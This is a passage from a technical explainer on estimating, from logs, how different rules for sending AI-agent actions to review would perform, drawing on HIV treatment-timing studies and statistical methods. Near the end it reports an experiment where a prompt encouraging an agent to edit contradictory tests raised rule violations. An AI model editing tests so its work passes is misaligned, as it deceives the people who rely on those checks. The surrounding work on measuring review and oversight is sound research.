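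The curve may also have the wrong shape. Cho and Sun proved that raising the threshold in their workflow doesn't always lower the error rate, so a curve that can only rise or only fall could hide the best setting. Martin, Santacatterina and Díaz (2024), in *Non-parametric efficient estimation of marginal structural models with multi-valued time-varying treatments*, treat the curve as an approximation to the true relationship. If its shape is wrong, the best-fitting curve depends on how much importance the analyst gives each treatment sequence. By the same logic, an organisation choosing between thresholds of 0.6 and 0.8 should not let the fit depend mostly on thresholds below 0.3, even if far more copies survive there. The organisation can check the curve against separate estimates for a few thresholds.

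### When to start HIV treatment

Epidemiologists used this approach to answer a question doctors had argued about for years, which was when to start HIV treatment. HIV destroys CD4 cells, which are part of the immune system, and treatment raises their number. Doctors used the CD4 count to decide when to start treatment, and the count also predicts illness and death. It therefore has the same role as the risk score, except that a lower count means more danger.

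In *When to Start Treatment?*, Cain, Robins and colleagues (2010) used records from a French hospital database to compare rules of the form "start within m months after the recorded CD4 count first drops below x". They tested 62 rules, with x from 200 to 500 cells per cubic millimetre in steps of 10 and m equal to 0 or 3. A patient who has counts of 480, 420 and 340, and starts treatment as soon as the last result arrives, has followed the m = 0 rule for every threshold from 350 to 420.

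The larger study came a year later from the HIV-CAUSAL Collaboration, a group of European and American cohorts. *When to initiate combined antiretroviral therapy to reduce mortality and AIDS-defining illness* (Cain, Logan and colleagues, 2011) began with 20,971 untreated patients who had counts of at least 500 and had never had an AIDS-defining illness. It analysed the 8,392 whose counts later fell to between 200 and 499, using a marginal structural model to compare thresholds between 200 and 500.

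The results are hazard ratios, which compare the rate of an event under two rules. A ratio above 1 means the event was more frequent than with a threshold of 500. The 95% confidence intervals are in brackets.

| Threshold for starting | Death | AIDS-defining illness or death |
|---|---|---|
| 350 | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.22) | 1.38 (1.23 to 1.56) |
| 200 | 1.20 (0.97 to 1.48) | 1.90 (1.67 to 2.15) |

Waiting until the count fell below 350 raised the combined rate of AIDS-defining illness and death by 38%, but had no visible effect on deaths alone. According to a summary in NEJM Clinician, treating 48 patients at 500 instead of 350 would prevent one such illness or death. Median follow-up was only 12 months, and 460 patients developed an AIDS-defining illness or died. The interval for deaths at 350 runs from a 16% reduction to a 22% increase, so the study did not establish that waiting was safe.

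The researchers also warn that doctors did not choose starting times at random, so some confounding may remain. *When to start antiretroviral treatment?*, a history of the controversy, reports the same objection to a 2009 study of more than 17,000 North American patients that also favoured early treatment. An editorial published with that study pointed out that patients who chose to start early might have differed in unmeasured ways that improved their survival. Weighting cannot correct for unrecorded differences between patients, or for the unrecorded staff hunches in the shop example.

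Even without hidden confounding, the best threshold is difficult to locate. Ewings, Ford and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal CD4 count for initiating HIV treatment*, simulated 1,000 observational studies of 3,000 patients each. With CD4 counts measured every three months and one month allowed for starting treatment, the true best threshold was 410. The estimates averaged 402, so there was little bias, but their standard error was 76. In 24% of the simulated studies, the estimated best threshold gave AIDS-free survival more than 0.5% below that of the true best threshold. A study of that size can identify a range of reasonable thresholds, but the peak of its fitted curve is an imprecise estimate of the best one.

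Treatment rules also allow for delay, because a patient may not see a doctor on the day a count falls. *The Impact of Different CD4 Cell-Count Monitoring and Switching Strategies on Mortality* (Ford, Robins and colleagues, 2015) studied when patients already on HIV treatment should switch to second-line drugs, and gave them a grace period of three four-week intervals. A copy was kept if the switch came in any of the three. The researchers specified that switches should be spread evenly over the grace period, so for a patient who had not yet switched, the probability of switching was 1/3 in the first interval, 1/2 in the second and 1 in the third. The weights compare these probabilities with the actual probabilities of switching. The shop would need the same method if its reviewers worked through a queue and the rule required a review within three steps of a high score.

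### Scores recorded at only some steps

Some actions may have no score, because the shop scores only every third action to save money or because the scoring service fails at busy times. The threshold rule has to specify what happens to these actions. It could let them through or apply the threshold to the most recent score. These are different rules and may give different results.

*Evaluation of adaptive treatment strategies in an observational study* (Kreif, Sofrygin and colleagues, 2018) examined this problem in the records of 51,179 people with type 2 diabetes. It compared four rules that intensify treatment when A1c, a measure of average blood sugar, first reaches 7%, 7.5%, 8% or 8.5%. Under these rules, a patient without a new test continued the existing treatment. *Marginal Structural Models to Assess Delays in Second-Line HIV Treatment Initiation* instead carried older measurements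 forward for up to 12 months, and ended a patient's follow-up after more than 12 months without a viral load test.

The timing of measurements may be informative. Kreif and colleagues point out that patients who have frequent tests may be sicker than those who rarely see a doctor, so testing can be a time-varying confounder. They therefore include in the history whether a test took place. In the shop, staff might request a score whenever a conversation looks suspicious. The request would then indicate risk even if the score was low. If the request also made review more likely, the analyst would need to include it when calculating the escalation probability. If the scoring service skipped actions at random, the missing scores would not cause confounding.

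The best threshold also depends on how often scores are available. In a separate simulation of 31 million patients, Ewings and colleagues found the following best thresholds for starting treatment.

| Time between CD4 counts | Best threshold | AIDS-free survival after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 350 | 86.6% |
| 3 months | 410 | 86.5% |
| 6 months | 460 | 86.3% |
| 12 months | 490 | 85.6% |

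Patients with yearly counts need a higher threshold because their counts can fall far before the next test. Keeping the threshold of 350 with yearly counts reduced survival to 83.0%. A gate that scores every third action probably needs a stricter threshold for the same reason. If so, a threshold's results on a log with a score for every action might not hold once the organisation scores fewer actions.

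But it could use the complete log to test less frequent scoring. Ford and colleagues did the equivalent with data from DART, a trial in Uganda and Zimbabwe. Researchers measured every participant's CD4 count every 12 weeks but withheld the results from the doctors of half the participants. To evaluate a rule with yearly counts, Ford and colleagues ignored the counts in between when deciding whether a patient's record matched the rule. They still used all the counts to calculate the weights, because the doctors who saw them could have acted on them.

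In the three-action example, suppose the rule scores only the first and third actions and lets the second through. The second action's score of 0.6 no longer affects the match, so the episode matches every threshold from 0.3 up to, but not including, 0.8. Its weight is still about 2.8, because the logging rule used that score and had a 50% chance of sending the action to review.

The DART analysis covered 2,946 patients, 625 treatment switches and 179 deaths. If patients switched at their first count below 100 or after certain serious illnesses, estimated survival over the next 240 weeks was 96% with counts every 12 or 24 weeks, 95% with a single count at the start, and 92% with no counts. Most of the benefit seems to come from the first count. But the confidence intervals for the three rules with at least one count overlap, so survival may still differ slightly between them.

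This approach assumes that the measurement has no effect except through the decisions that follow from it. A blood test probably meets this condition, and so does a scoring model that runs in the background. A score that the agent can read does not, because the agent may change its plan in response.

Kreif and colleagues evaluated testing schedules with and without this assumption. Without it, they had to keep only patients whose tests followed the target rule's schedule, which left so few that the standard errors rose sharply. With it, the estimates could become more precise, but the target rule sometimes required treatment decisions that doctors had rarely made. The shop could have the same problem. Suppose the logging rule reviews actions that score 0.95 with probability 0.95, and the target rule lets some of them through because it runs without their scores. Only one in 20 actions with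 that score went through unreviewed in the log, so each would need a weight of 20 for that decision alone.

### Similar histories and different decisions

Weighting requires a log in which similar histories led to different decisions. The HIV studies had this variation because doctors treated similar patients differently. DART had more variation by design, because doctors saw the CD4 counts of only half the participants and the trial changed its threshold for switching treatment in July 2006.

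A plain threshold rule provides no such variation. Suppose the shop has always reviewed actions that score above 0.7 and wants to test a threshold of 0.9. Of its 10,000 logged episodes, 1,500 contain a score above 0.7 but no higher than 0.9. The analyst must drop those copies, because the logging rule reviewed an action that the new rule would let through. The other 8,500 copies keep a weight of 1, and none of them can represent the missing group. The weights average 0.85 instead of 1, which reveals the gap, but self-normalised weighting would hide it by dividing by 8,500 instead of 10,000.

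If the shop has used a threshold of 0.7 for some episodes and 0.9 for others, it can compare those two settings directly, provided that nothing else changed. But it can't test 0.8 on an episode with one score of 0.75 and another of 0.85. With a threshold of 0.8, the shop would review only the action that scored 0.85, whereas it reviews both actions at 0.7 and neither at 0.9. The log could contain that pair of decisions only if the logging rule had made a separate random draw for each action.

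## Doubly robust, recursive and structural nested methods for long episodes

The complaint example had only two escalation decisions, but an agent that makes ten tool calls can face ten. The g-formula's errors can then accumulate over more steps, and weighting can use only the very few logged episodes that match the target rule throughout. If the logging rule reviews each call with probability 1/2, only one ten-call episode in 1,024 has no reviews. An analyst using weighting to evaluate a rule of never reviewing would have to rely on those episodes alone and give each a weight of 1,024.

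### Working backwards from the last decision

An analyst can avoid modelling the scores by starting at the end of the episode. Suppose the target rule reviews only high-scoring payments. In the log, harm occurred in 10% of reviewed high-scoring payments and 5% of unreviewed low-scoring ones. The analyst replaces each episode's recorded outcome with the harm rate for its score, even if the logging rule treated that payment differently. The target rule doesn't review summaries, so the analyst then averages these rates over the 5,000 episodes without a summary review. The result is (3,000 × 10% + 2,000 × 5%) / 5,000 = 8%, the same as with the g-formula.

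For longer episodes, let Y_t be the outcome recorded after decision t, for instance 1 if the episode's first harm happens there and 0 otherwise. The analyst then works back from the last step T with

Q_t(h, a) = E[ Y_t + V_{t+1}(H_{t+1}) | H_t = h, A_t = a ],

V_t(h) = Q_t(h, π(h)),

starting from V_{T+1} = 0. Here Q_t(h, a) is the expected outcome from step t onwards after decision a, with the target rule in force from the next step. V_t(h) is the same quantity when the target rule also makes the decision at step t. The policy value V(π) is the average of V_1 over all episodes.

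Machine-learning researchers call this fitted Q-evaluation when they estimate each Q_t by regression. Martin and colleagues call the same steps sequential regression. The analyst fits one regression per step and doesn't have to predict a score, but an error in one regression carries over to the regressions for earlier steps. If the regression for step ten underestimates harm, the analyst fits the regression for step nine to figures that are too low. Jiang and Li (2015) point out in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* that this kind of bias is generally hard to measure from the data.

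### Correcting the predictions at every step

Jiang and Li's remedy is to apply the doubly robust correction for single decisions at each step of the recursion. Let w_t be 1/p_t if the logged decision at step t matches the target rule and 0 if it doesn't. For each episode, starting from D_{T+1} = 0, the analyst computes

D_t = V̂_t(H_t) + w_t × [ Y_t + D_{t+1} − Q̂_t(H_t, A_t) ],

and the average of D_1 over all episodes is the estimate of V(π).

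Suppose the analyst's model is useless and predicts 20% harm for every episode. The target rule would review every high-scoring payment that had no summary review. The logging rule reviewed 80% of them, and 10% of those reviewed did harm. The reviewed payments have an average D_2 of 20% + 1.25 × (10% − 20%) = 7.5%. The other 20% keep the prediction of 20%, so the average for all high-scoring payments without a summary review is the correct 10%. The same calculation gives 5% for low-scoring payments, and the two groups together average 8%. At the first step, the episodes without a summary review average 20% + 2 × (8% − 20%) = −4%, the others keep 20%, and the overall average is again 8%. Negative individual values are acceptable because only the overall average is meaningful.

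The predictions have to come from different episodes than those they are applied to, so Jiang and Li split the log into parts, apply predictions from the other parts to each one, and average the results. On two standard simulated control tasks, their estimator was usually more accurate than weighting, although self-normalised weighting matched it in two of the eight comparisons. In those tasks, two to four numbers described the whole situation, so good predictions were much easier to make than they would be for an agent with a long text history.

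When the analyst also has to estimate the escalation probabilities, Martin and colleagues' estimator gives the right answer in large samples if either the outcome model or the escalation model is correct at each step, and which one is correct can change from step to step.

Targeted maximum likelihood estimation uses the same inputs but changes the predictions. At each step, the analyst shifts the predictions until their weighted average equals that of the outcomes they should predict, where each weight is the product of the weights up to that step. The analyst then passes the shifted predictions back to the previous step. In the example, this would lower the uniform prediction from 20% to 8%. The final estimate is an average of probabilities, so it always lies between 0% and 100%, whereas the doubly robust estimate can fall outside that range in a small log.

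None of this removes the problem of long episodes. Jiang and Li prove a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimator when the history can matter in any way, and their estimator reaches the bound if its predictions are perfect. The bound multiplies the variance that arises late in an episode by the square of the weights accumulated by then. Suppose the shop has 10,000 ten-call episodes in which the logging rule reviewed each call with probability 1/2. Without any reviews, 10% of episodes would do harm, and nothing in the history predicts which. The standard error of the estimated harm rate under a rule of never reviewing is then 10.1 percentage points with plain weighting and still 9.6 with a perfect model. To do better, the analyst needs outcomes recorded earlier in the episode or stronger assumptions.

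### Weights for single steps and for states

Per-decision weighting uses the earlier outcomes. A later escalation decision can't affect harm that has already happened, so the analyst weights each outcome only by the decisions up to that point:

V̂(π) = (1/n) Σ_i Σ_t (w_1 × … × w_t) × Y_t.

In the ten-call example, harm after the second call gets a weight of 4 instead of 1,024. The doubly robust recursion reduces to this weighting if every prediction is zero. The weighting helps when most harm comes early and the log records when it happened. It doesn't help with task success, which the shop knows only at the end, and the weights still grow with every step.

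State-based weighting replaces the product with a single ratio. The analyst estimates how often each state would occur under the target rule and divides by how often it occurred in the log. Suppose the state is whether the last tool call failed. If failures precede 15% of the logged steps but would precede 30% under the target rule, each such step gets a weight of 2. The analyst multiplies this by the usual weight for the current escalation decision and leaves out the weights for earlier decisions, so the weights need not grow with the length of the episode. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines such ratios with an outcome model in an estimator that needs only one of the two to be accurate.

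The method assumes that the current state contains everything in the history that affects what happens next. This is plausible for a simulated car, whose next position depends on its present position and speed, but doubtful for a language-model agent, which can reread earlier refusals, reviewers' comments and its own mistakes at every step. For example, two episodes may have the same order on file, pending refund and risk score, but the agent will probably behave differently if a reviewer in one of them wrote thirty steps earlier that the customer had made false claims before.

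If an analyst defines the state as the agent's whole context, nearly every state is unique and only one sequence of decisions leads to it, so the ratio becomes the same product of weights as before. A summary, such as the number of refusals and the last three scores, keeps the weights small but may leave out something the agent remembers. The analyst can check whether older parts of the history still help predict the next score once the summary is in the model. If they do, the summary is incomplete.

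### When the logging rule has a memory

The logging rule may also depend on the history, for example by requiring closer review of an agent after its first bad proposal. Jajoo (2026) proves in *Exponential Hardness of Off-Policy Evaluation under History-Dependent Logging* that a log from such a rule can cover every state well and still be almost useless.

The proof uses a corridor with two lanes that look identical. At each stage the agent can continue in its lane, take a gate to lane 0, or take a gate to lane 1. At the end it receives a reward with probability 25% in lane 0 and 75% in lane 1. The two candidate worlds differ only in the lane the agent enters if it continues at the first stage. The target rule always continues, so its value is 25% in one world and 75% in the other, and the analyst has to find out which.

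The logging rule picks its first action at random. After that, if it has never used a gate, it continues with probability 2/3; otherwise, it repeats its last gate with probability 2/3. Once the agent has passed through a gate, its lane no longer depends on the first stage, so the episode contains no information about which world it came from. In an episode of H stages, the chance of never using a gate is (1/3) × (2/3)^(H−2), which is about 15% for four stages and about one in 22,000 for 24.

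The theorem covers every H of at least 3. To estimate the target rule's value to within 1/8 with a failure probability of at most δ, where δ is no more than 1/4, the analyst needs a number of episodes proportional to (3/2)^H × log(1/δ). This holds although

- the logging rule takes each of the three actions with probability at least 1/6 after every history;
- from the second stage on, each lane accounts for at least a third of the logged episodes;
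- the later part of a logged episode distinguishes well between the lanes, on average over the logging rule's past behaviour;
- the analyst knows both candidate worlds and both rules completely and has unlimited computing power.

The coverage measures behind these conditions do not worsen as H grows, but the number of episodes needed does increase. For a 90% chance of success, the best possible estimator needs 43 episodes when each has four stages and 143,982 when each has 24. Jajoo's simulations match these figures.

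This is a constructed worst case, and it does not show that typical agent logs are so uninformative. The theorem also does not cover a stronger condition requiring the later part of the episode to distinguish the lanes after each particular history. The theorem applies only to a fixed log. If fresh episodes can be run under the target rule, seven are enough, however long the episodes are.

But an escalation log could have the same structure. Suppose every review repairs all the agent's mistakes so far. Episodes with at least one review then contain no information about what an early mistake leads to without review. Adding the rule's memory to the state makes state-based weighting valid again, but "no review so far" becomes a rare state in long episodes, and its weight grows as fast as the product did. A minimum review probability at each step therefore doesn't guarantee that a log is informative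 about whole episodes.

### The effect of one review

Structural nested mean models make the problem smaller by describing only what a review changes. The basic quantity, called a blip, is the effect of one review at one point when no reviews follow:

γ_t(h) = E[ Y(A_1, …, A_{t−1}, 1, 0, …, 0) − Y(A_1, …, A_{t−1}, 0, 0, …, 0) | H_t = h ].

The model is a formula for this effect, such as ψ₀ + ψ₁ × score, and the analyst estimates its coefficients by g-estimation. At the last step, if the analyst subtracts the correct effect from the outcome of every reviewed case, reviewed and unreviewed cases with the same history have the same average. For a single coefficient ψ, g-estimation finds the value at which

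Σ (A_i − e_i) × (Y_i − ψ A_i) = 0,

where e_i is the escalation probability.

The analyst works backwards, estimating the last effect first. In the complaint example, reviewing a high-scoring payment lowers harm from 50% to 10%, an effect of −40 percentage points, and reviewing a low-scoring one has no effect. The analyst removes the effect of payment reviews from the log by adding 0.40 to the outcome of every episode with a reviewed high-scoring payment. Vansteelandt and Joffe (2014), in *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation*, call this "peeling off" the later effects.

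| Summary reviewed | Episodes | Harmful in log | Reviewed high-scoring payments | Added back | Harm without payment review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 5,000 | 380 | 800 | 320 | 700 (14%) |
| No | 5,000 | 640 | 2,400 | 960 | 1,600 (32%) |

The difference is 18 points, which is correct. The analyst has used all 10,000 episodes, including the 4,400 that weighting had to discard, in which the payment went to review.

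The drawback is that the formula for the effect has to be right. If the analyst assumed that a payment review has the same effect at every score, g-estimation would estimate that effect at −16 points, the average over all payments. After removing that amount, the analyst would conclude that summary reviews prevent only 9 points of harm, half the true figure.

Vansteelandt and Joffe argue that structural nested models deserve more use than they get, particularly where some histories almost always lead to the same decision. G-estimation gives such histories little influence, whereas weighting gives a lot of influence to the rare cases in which the decision was different. If a logging rule reviews half of all actions with probability 0.5 and the other half with probability 0.01, and a review has the same effect on all of them, then by their formulas the variance of a weighted estimate is nearly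 seven times that of the g-estimate. If the effect differs between the two halves, however, the g-estimate mostly reflects the effect in the first half.

### Random review at every tool call

*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) applied structural nested models to AI agents. One of its benchmarks was τ-bench Retail, in which a customer-service agent looks up accounts and changes orders for simulated customers. Each time the agent proposed a tool call, the software sent it to review with probability 1/2 and otherwise executed it. The reviewer, a language model called GPT-6 Luna, could approve the call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. Because the reviewer was not a person, the results are weak evidence about human review. The agents ran on two small models, GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each model attempted 228 tasks ten times, giving 2,280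 episodes per model, and the outcome was task success.

The researchers estimated three quantities for each type of tool call:

- the effect of reviewing one call when later calls continue to go to review at random;
- the effect of reviewing one call when no later call goes to review;
- the gain from a rule that reviews every call of that type and nothing else, compared with never reviewing.

The first two can differ greatly. In the complaint example, a summary review reduces harm by 18 percentage points if no payment review follows. If payment reviews continue as in the log, it reduces harm by only 5.2 points (from 12.8% to 7.6%), because those reviews would have caught much of the harm anyway. The gain from a rule also reflects repeated reviews in one episode and how each review changes the calls that follow.

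For the first quantity, the logged episodes already continue in the required way, so the researchers could use the doubly robust estimator for single decisions with known probabilities, which stays reliable even if its outcome model is wrong. The other two quantities are harder to estimate because few logged episodes follow the rule being evaluated. Among episodes with ten tool calls, for example, only about two in 2,280 would have no reviews. The researchers therefore used g-estimation, with effects that depended on 24 features of the history, such as the proposed tool and whether an earlier call had failed. They let these effects differ between four phases of the conversation and estimated them backward from the last phase.

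To get the value of a rule π, they corrected each logged outcome for the decisions on which π and the log disagree:

V(π) = E[ Y + Σ_t (π(H_t) − A_t) × γ_t(H_t; π) ].

Here γ_t(h; π) is the effect of a review at step t when π makes all the later decisions. The formula adds this effect at steps where π would review but the log has no review, and subtracts it where the log has a review but π would not review. Each rule π needs its own fit because the effect of a review now depends on which later steps are reviewed.

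For GPT-5 nano, review appeared to raise task success for both database reads and writes. The 95% intervals for the effect of review were above zero for the tools that cancel orders and change items, but included zero for the tool that changes payments. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the average effect over all reads was close to zero, although reviewing requests for account details appeared to help.

The researchers then checked the method by running nine rules directly with GPT-5 nano, each for 456 episodes. The direct tests and the reused log both gave a positive estimated gain for every rule, and their 95% intervals overlapped in all nine cases. In eight of them, the direct estimate fell inside the interval from the log. This is encouraging, but intervals can overlap even when the underlying gains differ considerably. A success rate from 456 episodes has a margin of error of up to 4.6 percentage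 points, and the nine estimates from the log are not independent because they share the same data. The direct tests took 4,104 episodes, against 2,280 for the log, and the gap grows with each further rule the organisation compares.

In ToolSandbox, a simulated phone with 33 tools, the researchers collected 3,096 episodes per agent and scored each by how closely it met the task's requirements. With GPT-5 nano, reviewing time and calculation calls raised the score by 1.8 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 3.8. For one tool in that category, which builds a timestamp from a date and time, the effect was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). This makes the tool a candidate for targeted review, but the researchers examined 49 groups of calls and did not adjust the intervals for multiple comparisons. If review had no effect in any group, two or three of the 49 intervals would be expected to exclude zero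 by chance.

Estimates for rarely used tools had wide intervals. For the tool that converts seconds into hours and minutes, the estimates were compatible with either a large benefit or a large loss, and Claude Haiku 5.5 never proposed it. A team using the same design would learn least about its agent's rare calls, which may include the most dangerous ones.

A third experiment suggests that timing matters too. An agent running on Qwen3.5 Flash attempted coding tasks from ImpossibleBench, some of which had contradictory tests. After a failed attempt, the software sent either a neutral note or one encouraging the agent to break the rules by editing the tests. The note encouraging rule-breaking raised violations by 3.3 points (interval 0.6 to 6.1) after the first failure and by 9.4 points (2.9 to 15.9) when only one attempt remained, though the intervals overlap.

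The main weakness is the formula for the effects, which assumes that 24 hand-picked features capture how the effect of a review varies. The random draws guarantee exchangeability but not this assumption, and if it fails, the intervals for the second and third quantities may be wrong. For the first quantity, the structural nested model and the doubly robust estimator gave almost identical results, but Sawarni and colleagues note that this agreement would not show that the model is right when later reviews follow a different rule. For ToolSandbox, they also chose the model's structure after looking at diagnostics from the data, and the intervals do not account for that choice. They acknowledge that stronger agents may already have saturated these benchmarks, so the effects could differ for agents with harder tasks.

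### Choosing between the methods

All the methods for changing inputs require consistency, sequential exchangeability and positivity. They differ in what else the analyst has to get right.

| Method | What the analyst must model | What it assumes about history | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| g-formula | Every changing input and the outcome | The models capture how earlier inputs and decisions affect later ones | Errors accumulate over the simulated steps |
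| Weighting whole episodes | Nothing if the log has the escalation probabilities, apart from any curve across thresholds | Nothing further | Few long episodes match the target rule, and their weights are huge |
| Per-decision weighting | As for whole episodes | Nothing further | Weights still grow with each step, and outcomes known only at the end gain nothing |
| State-based weighting | How often each state occurs under the target rule | The current state contains everything relevant to what follows | Bias if the agent or the logging rule remembers more than the state includes |
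| Fitted Q-evaluation | The expected outcome at each step | The regressions capture how history affects the outcome | Errors pass back to earlier steps, with no warning where the log has few relevant decisions |
| Sequential doubly robust estimation | The expected outcome at each step, and any unknown escalation probabilities | Nothing further if the probabilities are known | Large weights in long episodes, and estimates that can fall outside the possible range |
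| Targeted maximum likelihood | As for sequential doubly robust estimation | As for sequential doubly robust estimation | Large weights make the shifts in the predictions unstable |
| Structural nested models with g-estimation | The effect of one review after each kind of history | The effect depends on history only through the chosen features | Biased effects and misleading intervals if the formula is wrong |

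## Actions that are rarely escalated: positivity and overlap

To predict what would happen if it reviewed every refund, the shop needs to know how much harm low-risk refunds do after review. Its log contains 7,000 low-risk refunds, but reviewers saw only 140 of them. Positivity holds because each of the 7,000 had a 2% chance of review, but 140 reviewed refunds provide little evidence. Overlap is the extent to which the log contains the decisions the target rule would make, and positivity is only the minimum condition for it.

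### Impossible decisions and unlikely ones

A structural violation of positivity occurs when the logging rule could never have made the target rule's decision for some kind of action. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a primer for stroke researchers, gives an example. Under current guidelines, patients who arrive more than 24 hours after a stroke are ineligible for clot-dissolving drugs, so a registry of patients treated under those guidelines can't show what the drugs would do for late arrivals.

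In a chance violation, the decision was possible but the log happens to contain no example of it. Suppose 30 of the shop's low-risk refunds go to a bank account that the customer added the same day. If each refund has a 2% chance of review, there is a 55% chance that reviewers saw none of them.

A longer log can fix a chance violation of positivity but not a structural one. Both appear as an empty cell in a table of counts. An organisation that wrote its own escalation rule can tell them apart by looking up the escalation probability, whereas a medical researcher has to judge whether doctors would ever have made the missing decision.

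### What a fixed threshold leaves out

Under a plain threshold rule, every escalation probability is 0 or 1. The shop in the earlier example has always used a threshold of 0.7, so its log has no unreviewed actions above 0.7 and can't show what would happen under a higher threshold. It also can't show the effect of lowering the threshold to 0.5, because it has no reviewed actions between 0.5 and 0.7. In both cases, the missing outcomes are for exactly the actions whose escalation would change under the new threshold.

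Evaluators can avoid part of this problem by using saved runs of finished work or by replaying runs with a stricter stopping gate, but neither method is enough if the shop's reviewers correct refunds or its gate lets the agent try again.

Inverse probability weighting can fail without any visible sign when the logs lack decisions that the target rule would make. In *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies Under Deterministic Logging Policies*, Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026) study recommendation systems that always show the same list in the same situation. They prove that weighting underestimates the target rule's value by the amount the missing decisions would have contributed, because it counts their outcomes as zero.

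Suppose the shop had reviewed all 500 high-risk refunds and nothing else, and now wants to know how much harm would occur with no review. No high-risk refund went unreviewed, so these refunds add zero to the weighted estimate, as if they were all harmless. The estimate includes only 35 harmful low-risk refunds and 100 harmful medium-risk ones, or 1.35% of the 10,000. The true figure is 2.85%, because the high-risk refunds would add another 150, so the estimate makes having no review look too safe. If the analyst counts harmless refunds instead, the same method gives 93.65% when the true figure is 97.15%, which makes having no review look too dangerous.

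Tanaka and colleagues get around the problem by using the randomness of users' clicks. An escalation log might contain similar randomness if a language model assigns the scores and gives the same action 0.68 on one call and 0.72 on another. The analyst could score each action many times to estimate its chance of exceeding the 0.7 threshold, and use that as the escalation probability. This would help only with actions that score close to the threshold.

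### Automatic gates and human discretion

Li, Ding and Mealli (2022), in *Bayesian Causal Inference*, divide the assumption behind most causal studies into unconfoundedness (also called exchangeability) and overlap. Escalation rules often satisfy one in a way that weakens the other.

An automatic gate whose inputs are all in the log satisfies exchangeability. Given those inputs, its decision is fixed, so it can't depend on an unrecorded cause of harm. But two actions with the same inputs always get the same decision, so there is no overlap.

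Human discretion creates overlap because staff sometimes review actions that their colleagues would let through. The analyst then has to ask why they reviewed them. Suppose experienced staff choose 140 low-risk refunds to review, rather than drawing them at random. Without review, 4% of the refunds they choose would do harm, compared with 0.5% of all low-risk refunds. If review prevents 60% of the harm, as it does for low-risk refunds in general, 1.6% of the chosen refunds still do harm.

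An analyst who treats these 140 as a random sample estimates that reviewing all 7,000 would leave 112 harmful refunds, when the true figure is 14. The harm rate among unreviewed refunds is 0.43%, so review appears to almost quadruple the rate when it cuts it by more than half. Overlap checks can't detect the mistake because the weights are the same as with a random draw.

Adding whatever the staff could see to the recorded history, to try to restore exchangeability, makes comparable cases rarer. *Positivity Sized-Up Effectively* (Hofstede, 2026), a master's thesis on measuring overlap, gives the example of a study of social benefits that records seven characteristics, each with two to five categories. The study would need at least 8,640 people to observe every combination both with and without the benefit. With an automatic gate, the analyst has to account only for the gate's inputs, however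 much else the log contains.

The shop's original rule satisfies both conditions because it draws refunds at random with a probability that depends only on the recorded risk class. The remaining problem is that some of those probabilities are very small.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted cases that would carry as much information as the weighted ones:

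ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i².

The effective sample size equals the number of cases if every weight is the same, and it falls as a few cases make up more of the total weight. To evaluate a rule that reviews everything, the analyst keeps the 1,090 reviewed refunds, and each low-risk one has a weight of 1/0.02 = 50. The 140 low-risk reviews make up 1.4% of the log but 70% of the total weight, so the effective sample size is only about 275 out of 10,000.

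| Target rule | Refunds kept | Largest weight | Effective sample size | Harm | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 8,910 | 10 | 6,550 | 2.85% | 0.41 |
| High risk only | 9,310 | 1.25 | 9,240 | 1.60% | 0.14 |
| Medium and high risk | 7,810 | 5 | 4,950 | 0.85% | 0.14 |
| Everything | 1,090 | 50 | 275 | 0.64% | 0.29 |

The harm rates are averages over many possible logs, and the shop has only one. The expected number of harmful refunds among the 140 low-risk reviews is 0.28, so about three logs in four would contain none. The analyst would then estimate 0.50% harm for reviewing everything, when the true rate is 0.64%, and conclude that review eliminates all low-risk harm. About one log in five would contain exactly one such refund, which would count as 50. That would raise the estimate to about 1.00% and make reviewing everything look worse than reviewing only medium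 and high risk.

The standard error is also misleading in the more common case, where the low-risk reviews include no harmful refund. The estimated variance in that class is then zero, and the usual formula gives a standard error of about 0.12 percentage points instead of 0.29. The estimate with the weakest support would appear to be the most precise of the four.

The effective sample size does not depend on outcomes, so it is an imperfect guide to precision. The no-review rule has the second-highest effective sample size in the table but the largest standard error. More than half of its harm comes from high-risk refunds, and the log has only 50 high-risk refunds that were not reviewed. Each has a weight of 10, and about 15 of them did harm.

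### Several rare decisions in one episode

Small probabilities multiply when an episode has several decisions. If the logging rule reviews each low-risk action with probability 0.02, it reviews all three actions in about one of every 125,000 episodes that have three. A log of 10,000 such episodes would very likely contain none with all three reviews. If it did contain one, that episode would have a weight of 125,000 and determine the whole estimate.

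Only the decisions that the logging rule rarely makes cause this problem. A rule that reviews just the first of the three actions matches about 1.9% of the episodes, so each matching episode gets a weight of about 52. A rule that reviews none of them matches 94%. The shop can therefore evaluate a rule much more easily if it departs from past practice at one step of a long episode than if it departs at every step.

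Even balanced probabilities don't remove the problem, as the earlier example of episodes with ten tool calls showed. Kennedy (2017), in *Nonparametric causal effects based on incremental propensity score interventions*, calculates that a trial with ten coin-flip decisions would need nearly 12,000 patients to have less than a 1% chance of missing at least one sequence. Even then, many sequences would have only a few patients.

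### Checking the overlap

According to *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance*, positivity is the only one of the three basic assumptions that an analyst can check directly against the data. Researchers often don't check it. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data* reviewed 79 studies and found that 54 never mentioned positivity and only 20 reported checking for violations.

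The simplest check is a table that counts reviewed and unreviewed actions for each action type and score range. The following example uses invented figures for the shop's low-risk refunds.

| Low-risk refunds | Number | Reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| To the original card | 6,600 | 132 |
| As a voucher | 350 | 7 |
| To a new bank account | 50 | 1 |

If refunds to new accounts respond differently to review, the log's only evidence about that difference is one case. The effective sample size of 275 does not reflect this limitation, because it would be the same if all 140 reviews had been of card refunds.

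The analyst should also check the distribution of the weights, especially the largest weight and the heaviest cases' share of the total. An average weight below 1 can also be a sign of missing cases. In the example where the shop reviewed all its high-risk refunds and nothing else, the weights for a rule of no review average 0.95 because 5% of the refunds have no counterpart. But when some weights are large, the average is too noisy to detect missing cases this way. For the rule that reviews everything, the average varies by about 0.06 from log to log by chance, which is enough to hide a missing group of 5%.

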